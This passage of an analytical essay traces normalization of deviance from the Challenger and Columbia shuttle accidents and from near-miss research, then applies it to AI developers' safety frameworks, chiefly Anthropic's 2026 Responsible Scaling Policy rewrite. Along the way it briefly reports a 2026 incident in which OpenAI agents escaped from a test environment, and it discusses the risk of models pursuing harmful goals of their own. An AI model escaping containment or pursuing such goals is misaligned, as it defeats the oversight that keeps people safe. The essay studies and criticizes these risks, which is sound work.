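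The burn of April 1985 was nearly twice as deep as this supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, later suggested to the boosters' manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that it should have cast doubt on the calculation for the segment joints as well. But NASA had found an explanation that applied only to that one joint. Before each launch, workers tested the seals with compressed air, and at the pressure they had used, putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. NASA doubled the pressure for later flights, but the stronger air blasts also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights under the original test, 56% after a first increase in pressure, and 88% after the second.

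A launch constraint was meant to stop flights until engineers had solved a problem or shown that it would not recur. Mulloy imposed this one and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the problem, although his team was still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that NASA had rejected the recommendation and that the entry marking the problem closed was a mistake.

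### How the burden of proof reversed

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time on January 28. In the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F. The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* recounts that, the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice. Thiokol's managers conferred for half an hour and then withdrew the advice.

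Their head of engineering, Robert Lund, testified that his team had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify the danger.

There was evidence, though. In Thiokol's own tests, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when the managers compared only the damaged flights, they saw no pattern in the temperatures. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

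The gaps in the evidence should have kept the shuttle on the ground, but they became a reason to launch once the engineers had to prove danger. The same reversal makes non-inferiority trials permissive, except that at NASA nobody had rewritten the rule. Lund said he didn't notice the change until several days later.

### Mistake or misconduct

The Commission concluded that managers had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan disagrees about what this means. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains how the damage could look harmless to the people who dealt with it at the time. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When something new happened, as in the record cold of January 1985, engineers thought the circumstances were unlikely to recur. Once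 burns were common, they looked like normal behavior for the shuttle. The shuttle was in effect an experimental vehicle with something wrong on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out.

Senior officials depended on the project's own engineers for information, which lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage discussed the cold, but the one-page version that reached the top-level review didn't mention temperature. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the division of work conceals the danger without anyone intending it.

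Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes starting out expecting to find misconduct. She picked the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report and discovered, after more than a year on the project, that NASA's rules had allowed all three. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed procedure would therefore have passed much of what went wrong.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same course of events behind NASA's second lost shuttle. Insulating foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft for years, against the design requirements, and in 2003 a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The Board thought the decisive moment with both the foam and the O-rings was when NASA first accepted the problem, because that set a precedent. After that, the range of past experience stretched like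 "an elastic waistband" to take in each larger deviation. The Board did not reach this view independently of Vaughan, who worked on its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she says in *NASA Revisited*.

The Board also noted that NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, over faults, such as damaged wiring, that could obviously destroy a shuttle. So the same managers could still act on a clear danger while under the same pressure to launch. Drift affected the ambiguous, recurring problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

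### Why earlier flights proved so little

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Commission and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Managers often pointed to the flights that had already returned safely.

Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful shuttle launches. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was nearly 100%. The perfect record was likely under both estimates, so it was weak evidence for choosing between them. With 95% confidence, it ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight.

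Feynman's deeper objection was that the flights had not gone as designed. NASA officials took comfort in a "safety factor of three", because the rings had burned to only a third of the depth at which they failed in a test. He compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam should not have cracked at all, so nobody would say the bridge had a safety factor of three. Since NASA didn't understand why some burns were deeper than others, it had no grounds for expecting the next one to stay within the same range.

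He found a similar slide in the standards for the shuttle's main engines. American aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA moved toward counting only a blade that had broken completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. An AI developer could likewise claim that it had never crossed a capability threshold by redefining what counts as crossing one.

Feynman called the launches "a kind of Russian roulette". The Columbia board considered this unfair, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that he may die, whereas NASA's staff sincerely thought each flight was safe. But Feynman's criticism holds even if they were sincere, because surviving a risk is weak evidence of safety.

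### Near misses and slow changes in the laboratory

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, directly tests whether a lucky escape makes people bolder. A case history can't show this because so much else was going on. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen later described the experiments in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a project manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. In one of three versions, the mission succeeded without a problem. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that saved the mission. In the third, the flaw caused the same problem, but the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the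 lucky escape as after the problem-free success, although the escape had revealed that the flaw was real.

Another experiment put volunteers in charge of a Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

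Both groups said they believed the 40% figure, and those who knew of the earlier escapes were just more comfortable with it. The earlier storms don't seem to have convinced them that 40% was too high, though that might have been a reasonable conclusion. This is awkward for any developer that relies on numerical risk estimates to keep its judgment steady, since people may become more willing to accept the same estimate.

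*When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments on people whose job was to catch others cheating. In the main design, volunteers acted as auditors and approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They earned more by approving high estimates, but had to pay $5 if caught approving an exaggerated one. Over 16 rounds, the estimates rose to the same suspicious level, either in small steps or in a single jump. Volunteers were about twice as likely to approve the high estimates after small steps, partly because they had not noticed the change.

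That fits the O-rings well, but the evidence calls for caution. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. It would be better to have an independent replication of the 2009 paper before relying on its numbers. Small steps may also make reviewers more accepting of wrongdoing without making people more likely to commit it themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), found that volunteers were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when they got the chance at once than when they had worked up to it through minor ones.

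### What the next generation takes as normal

Everyone in those experiments could, in principle, have remembered the starting point, but the marine biologist Daniel Pauly was worried about people who had never seen it. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), he argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as natural and measures losses from there. If a stock shrinks by 30% during each of four successive careers, only 24% of the original is left, but no scientist has seen a loss of more than 30%.

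Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Later scientists would hardly have expected tuna in those waters.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for the effect in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Some of the oldest had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

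Much of this only reflects the fact that older fishers have seen more. They have also had more days on which to make a record catch, though that can hardly explain a 25-fold difference. The better evidence for a shifting baseline is that few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had been productive, even though people who remembered both were still alive.

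Sarah Papworth and colleagues, in *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (2009), set two conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted in this way. The environment must really have changed, because otherwise young people who see no decline may be right. The changes that people perceive must also agree with the biological data, since old people may just be nostalgic. If both conditions hold and younger people perceive less change, the researchers call it generational amnesia. If people who lived through the change believe that things were always as they are now, they call it personal amnesia.

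A shifting baseline is in people's memories, unlike the moving baselines in some safety frameworks, which are written down where anyone can read them and object. It can affect even a developer whose framework names a fixed date. Staff might correctly compare a new model with the tools of 2021 but not share their predecessors' sense of how large a difference is "meaningful".

There is some reason to expect this drift at AI companies because they grow fast. If a company doubles its staff every year, at most a quarter of the people there today were there two years ago. But AI companies publish dated frameworks and test reports, so an outsider can recover much of the earlier standard from those documents. Informal practice, such as which test results would have made a team delay a release in 2023, is harder to reconstruct.

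Nobody appears to have surveyed AI developers' staff as Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed fishers, so for now applying the effect to AI is an analogy. Papworth and colleagues' conditions suggest how to test whether the effect occurs there. Researchers would first have to show from records that the bar had fallen. That is not obvious, because Anthropic and OpenAI put stricter safeguards on some of their 2025 models than on earlier ones. Researchers could then ask staff who joined in different years what used to be enough to stop a release, and compare their answers with the records.

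### Reassurance from a rival's quiet record

NASA had no competitor flying shuttles, so it could take reassurance only from its own flights. An AI developer can also take reassurance from other companies' releases. Suppose that Alder, one of the three invented developers, weakens its filters so that 20 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get through instead of 10, and a year passes without a disaster. Birch's reviewers might then feel that the year has shown 20 to be safe. They might approve Birch's next model with 18 getting through, a result that would have worried them a year earlier.

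Birch's reviewers would honestly have come to believe that the danger was smaller. Birch would not be using Alder as an excuse, and it would not need to invoke a competitor-relative clause. The belief could enter through an ordinary review, such as the one under section 4.2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which already covers other developers' models.

A year without an attack is weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown. Suppose Alder's old filters would have let through one successful attack every 20 years on average, and the weaker ones would let through one every 10 years. The chance of a year without an attack is then about 95% with the old filters and 90% with the new. Alder has doubled the danger, but very probably nobody will see a difference that year.

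Birch also knows less about Alder than NASA knew about its own shuttles. After each flight, NASA's engineers took the boosters apart and saw the burned rings, even if they drew the wrong conclusion. Birch can see that Alder's model has caused no public disaster, which is reassuring, but it can't see warning signs such as how many dangerous users Alder's monitoring team stopped, or how narrowly.

The reassurance can then seem to grow as it passes from one company to the next. When deciding, Cedar can point to two companies that released models with weak filters and had no trouble. But Birch relied on Alder's record, so its choice was not an independent judgment. That reliance would make the first condition for a ratchet hold in practice, because a rival's crossing would change Birch's bar even if no clause in Birch's framework allowed it.

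The evidence for this last step is indirect. The volunteers in the rover experiment were reassured by escapes they had only been told about, which suggests that people don't need to have taken the earlier risk themselves. But those escapes involved the same rover. Researchers could easily test whether another company's luck has the same effect by telling some volunteers that a competitor's rover had survived the storms.

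A rival's record can also be useful evidence. If Alder published its near misses as well as its successes, and the two developers' models and users were similar, Birch would be right to learn from that record. The value of "no incidents so far" as evidence depends on who was looking, and for what.

### Do AI laboratories fit the pattern?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the organizations building AI are drifting as NASA did. It compares AI laboratories with the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. It draws four mechanisms from these cases and the earlier literature: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

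Boeing's case most closely resembles a race between AI developers. After its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing put larger engines on its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Software compensated for the engines' effect on handling. Boeing first meant the software for rare situations, then gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

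Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because each had ended badly. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, the cases can therefore show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. If a hundred organizations drifted in the same way and three had accidents, a study of those three would look the same. They also cite a review of 33 studies from five industries, including oil, aviation and healthcare, that found signs of these mechanisms in every industry. This suggests that drift is common, but not that it usually ends in disaster. Vaughan has since studied the opposite kind of case in a book on air traffic control. Vaughan (2024) lists the book as her "negative case", a study of how a risky system gets things mostly right.

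The evidence from AI is uneven across the four mechanisms.

Pressure to produce is the easiest to accept, given the competition among developers. But Barkett and colleagues also say that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this are general writings on AI races and superintelligence from 2018 or earlier, including Armstrong and colleagues' model, and are too early to cover any recent release decision. There is also evidence against the claim, because Anthropic and OpenAI still treated doubt as a reason for caution when they released Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5-Thinking.

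On false assurance, the paper says that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. This mechanism is the closest to the O-rings, but there is little evidence for it in AI. The paper's source for this claim dates from 2021, before any of the safety frameworks existed. The paper also cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The breach shows that containment can fail, but not that people had grown used to failures. OpenAI published a report on it and said it would change its framework, whereas NASA's first response to a burned O-ring was to leave it out of the next review. A better test will be whether OpenAI judges later escapes against the expectation that agents stay inside their tests, or is relieved that they were less serious than the Hugging Face breach.

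The most direct evidence for structural secrecy comes from former employees. Barkett and colleagues name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI, and say that several such accounts describe standards eroding as releases passed without visible harm. These first-hand reports deserve weight, but people who leave in protest are not typical of those who stay. A complaint like Leike's, that the company put "shiny products" before safety, may also describe a deliberate choice of priorities. If so, it is evidence that the bar was lowered, but not that this happened unnoticed.

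Independent oversight of AI is certainly weak, but "erosion" may be the wrong word. The American aviation regulator once did more of its own checking and gradually handed the work to Boeing's employees, whereas most AI developers have never had a regulator of that kind. Never having had one may be just as dangerous as losing one, but it isn't evidence of drift over time.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is conceptual and that the public evidence fits organizations learning under difficult conditions as well as ones that are drifting. They add that people in AI worry about such failures far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but they think awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same. NASA's history supports this to some extent, since the agency repeated the pattern with Columbia after a very public investigation of the Challenger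 disaster.

### Signs in safety reports and minutes

This kind of drift leaves few traces in a framework, so readers are more likely to find it in the paperwork for individual releases. The most telling detail there is what a result is compared with. NASA's reviewers wrote that burns were "within the data base" of earlier flights, and later called foam strikes "in-family". An AI developer's equivalents might be "consistent with previous models", "no new risk" or "in line with industry experience". Such a phrase may be true and still hide a long drift. Readers can check by comparing the release's report directly with the oldest report on the same problem, which serves as a fixed baseline.

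Looking for failed predictions also helps. If a report from last spring said that a misuse filter would miss at most 10 requests in 1,000 but it missed 19, the next report should explain what was wrong with the prediction. Raising the maximum to 20 without explanation would repeat what NASA did with the O-rings. So would explaining only the latest case without asking whether the same flaw undermines the tests of other safeguards.

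Exceptions need their own list, with dates and names. One waiver may be sensible, but six in a row for the same problem mean that the rule no longer applies, especially if the person who grants them is also responsible for the launch. An auditor should also check whether each problem was closed because somebody tested a repair or because somebody asked to tidy up the list.

In meeting minutes, the burden of proof falls on whoever has to answer the questions. "What evidence do we have that this is unsafe?" puts it on the people urging caution, and a note that they "could not quantify the concern" suggests that they lost for lack of data. If the minutes then record approval without any new evidence of safety, the burden has reversed. Omissions from the record can also be a sign. *The Silent Safety Program* describes the Presidential Commission's surprise that, after many hours of testimony,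 no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited them to the telephone conference on the night before the launch.

A board member can check for structural secrecy by asking for the technical team's full report on one unresolved problem and comparing it with the summary that reached the board. Any summary loses some detail, but omitting the condition under which the danger was greatest, as NASA's did with the cold, is a sign of structural secrecy.

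Reassurance drawn from rivals' releases is likely to appear as a passing remark, such as "comparable models have been available since March without incident". The reader can ask how anyone knows this, how long an incident would take to come to light, and whether the decision would have been the same without the remark.

None of these signs proves drift. Engineers often learn that an early limit was too strict, and a report that relaxes it may look much like one of NASA's. But a team that has really learned this can explain why the danger is smaller than it had thought and under what conditions that holds, while a team that has drifted relies mainly on the fact that nothing has happened yet.

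## Judging whether rivals caused a change in the rules

A developer may loosen its framework because its standards have drifted, because its engineers have learned that an old limit was too strict, or because a rival has gone ahead with weaker safeguards. Only the third cause can make one developer's weaker safeguards lower the bar for the next, but all three can produce the same new text. Critics and companies then argue about motives, often without agreeing on what evidence would settle the question.

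### Five tests

A change counts as part of a ratchet if it passes all of these:

1. Timing: a rival crossed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards before the developer changed its rules.
2. Reason: the developer gave the rival's conduct as its reason, or documents show that it was.
3. Level: the bar fell, so the developer now requires less at the same level of danger.
4. Alternatives: better measurement or better safeguards do not explain the change.
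5. Persistence: the developer has not reversed the change.

It is quickest to check first whether the revision lowered the bar, since nothing else matters if it did not. This requires checking both what triggers the safeguards and what the safeguards are, because a revision can tighten one and loosen the other.

Timing alone is weak evidence, because AI developers release models so often that almost any revision follows some rival's release. A stated reason alone is also weak evidence, because a company may cite a rival as an excuse for a change it already wanted. If the developer cites rivals but no crossing came first, it acted on what it expected them to do. Such a change can still lead other developers to loosen their rules in turn, though a rule requiring proof of a rival's crossing would have prevented it.

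Two small changes at Anthropic show how the tests work. According to Anthropic's (2026) policy update log, in 2024 the company finished a round of dangerous-capability evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it put its security standard into force, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's filters than to obtain a copy stolen by an employee.

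Both changes lowered the bar in some respect, but neither is evidence of a ratchet. Anthropic didn't attribute either to a rival, and they may have been sensible corrections or the kind of drift NASA showed when it widened its limits for burned seals.

### What Anthropic rewrote in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is a much harder case. Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for the rewrite, but it kept its existing protections.

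Earlier versions matched each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, this implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. The new version dropped that language. (Both work at GovAI, but they were giving their own views.)

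For each threshold, Version 3.0 lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

The two lists are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

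The lists differ much more at the threshold for automated AI research. There, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Making that argument would probably require Level 4 security on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to finish some ambitious security research, log all critical development work and search the logs for problems, examine its models' behavior systematically, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. These are substantial tasks, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

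To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the total risk from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company has met at least some of these goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached its goal for testing its own filters almost three months early, in October.

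The rewrite also changed how Anthropic may use marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Under the 2024 escape clause, nobody had to check the claim that Anthropic's share was small. The new rule still sets no limit on how large that share may be.

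### Starting low instead of starting high

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

This matters for the most capable future models, as the table shows, even though safeguards depend on rivals either way.

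| What Anthropic can establish | Policy of 2024–25 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| Too little to tell | Strong safeguards | Existing protections and its own plans |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Strong safeguards, unless Anthropic decides to lower them | Existing protections and its own plans |

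The biggest difference is in the third row, which covers cases where Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old default kept strong safeguards in place in these cases, and the new one does not. This row will probably apply often, because Anthropic expects to lack the information "in many cases". The burden of making a case about rivals has therefore moved from people inside the company who want weaker safeguards to those who want stronger ones.

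In the last row, the old policy was stricter as written, but its escape clause set no minimum level of protection. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections even if every rival abandons similar ones, though Anthropic can still revise the policy.

The old rules were also less definite than they look, because Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. It had promised strong safeguards for future models without deciding what most of those safeguards would be.

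### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a commitment. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that pass its threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release as long as necessary, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
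- Competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay until it can.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor's measure is significantly more effective, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay.

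Suppose two competitors are close behind Anthropic, one with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply, and the second doesn't apply because it requires *all* close competitors to be safe. One careless company can therefore release Anthropic from any promise to delay. A secretive company can too, even if its safeguards are excellent, because Anthropic needs strong evidence of them.

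The promise about better safeguards works in the opposite direction, because it compares Anthropic with the best company instead of the worst. It resembles the European rule that new trains must be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and Freund welcome it for this reason and encourage other companies to copy it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 8, kept all three commitments. It also contains an assurance Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The assurance makes clear that Anthropic may pause but does not require it to.

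Other revisions between April and July tightened some rules and loosened others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which strengthens oversight. But Anthropic now must share the completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

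In May, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which lowers the threshold, but the model has to replace expertise that only a few hundred or so specialists have, which probably raises it. Anthropic now suggests comparing the model with a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

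As of December 2, the list of versions kept by Anthropic (2026) still had 3.4 as the latest.

### The AI research threshold

Another change in February may have had little to do with rivals. Until then, a model would reach the next threshold for automated AI research if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. A higher threshold covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept only a version of the higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

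Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgments were more subjective than it would like. Its own models were therefore approaching the threshold, and Anthropic would have faced this problem even without competitors.

Difficulty of measurement is a good reason to replace a threshold, but the new one was hardly easier to measure. Anthropic had to explain in April that the new threshold meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Progress has doubled only if one year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling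 researchers' output might bring much less, because progress also depends on computing power and other things.

In the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused and that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

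In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without the tools, and they bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but overall progress isn't accelerating. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The higher threshold had been in place for less than nine months when Anthropic reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, a judgment based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

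Anthropic's models may have crossed the line earlier than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That is close to the doubling in the policy, but the measures differ, since the policy covers progress in capabilities as a whole and compares it with progress made without much help from AI.

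Meeting the threshold gives Appendix A practical importance, since Anthropic apparently expects to have a highly capable model soon. Whether Anthropic then has to delay depends largely on what it can learn about its competitors.

### The reasons Anthropic and its staff gave

In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons that it thought made the old structure unworkable in combination.

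The first was that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick biological tests, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which did not settle the question. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

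Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US federal government in particular had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

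Rivals are central to Anthropic's policy. The company argues there that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

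Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, puts more weight on flaws in the old one. He had wanted to change it for about a year. He thought the next safety levels required protection that Anthropic could not achieve in time without stopping, perhaps for years, so declaring that a model had crossed the line would have badly hurt the company. This created strong pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but he wanted to remove it. He also argues that a company works harder toward an ambitious but achievable goal than toward one that looks impossible.

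Karnofsky makes a good point about pressure, which the O-ring engineers also faced. But Anthropic could have dealt with it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, while keeping the consequences for crossing it. Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic didn't want those consequences at all. He believes that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would merely look alarmist if it stopped on ambiguous evidence. So his case also rests partly on what rivals would probably do, though not on anything they had done.

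Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they conclude that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign for such regulation harder than it has.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many critics thought the promise to pause was the whole point of the policy. Some recall Anthropic employees telling them it was binding, and say that people chose jobs partly because they believed this. These critics say everybody expected the company to adjust thresholds, but removing the consequence of crossing one breaks a promise. They think a company that drops a commitment when it becomes difficult to keep was never really committed to it.

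The critics also worry that other companies can more easily treat proof that the risk is acceptable as unnecessary if even the company best known for caution no longer has to provide it before going ahead.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was always conditional, because the policy had an escape clause and the company had always been free to revise the text. This is true, but the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

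Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive on closer study. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they thought unlikely. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about the limits of its commitment rather than keep one it won't follow.

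The argument is persuasive as a comparison of those three options, but there were others in between. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It could also have promised a pause of limited length, which would have set it back less in the race.

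Estimates of how far the bar fell also depend on how firm people thought the old promise was. Suppose someone thought the old policy had a 20% chance of producing a pause when one was needed, and gives the new one a 5% chance. They would say the rewrite lowered the chance by 15 percentage points. Someone who gives the new policy the same 5% chance but had fully believed the old promise would put the drop at 95 points. Defending the rewrite by saying the promise was never firm therefore makes the change look smaller, but it also makes the old policy look worse.

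### Applying the tests

The table gives a verdict on the two main changes separately, because they probably had different causes.

| Test | Dropping the implied pause | Replacing the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Not met | Not met |
| Reason | Met | Not shown |
| Level | Met for future models, not for existing protections | Met |
| Alternatives | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| Persistence | Met so far | Met so far |

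Anthropic named no rival that had crossed a threshold without safeguards. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", and the sentence was still there in July. This shows that Anthropic was acting on a prediction, but not that its rivals were behaving well, because the situation could have failed to arise simply because nobody had paused.

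The policy and Kaplan's remark make clear that Anthropic dropped the pause because of competition. Appendix A supports this, since Anthropic still promises to delay if no competitor is close or if all of them are careful, and it would not need those conditions if competition had played no part. The documented difficulty with the AI research threshold concerned Anthropic's own models. The competitive argument for the whole rewrite may have influenced the change to that threshold too, but Anthropic did not say so.

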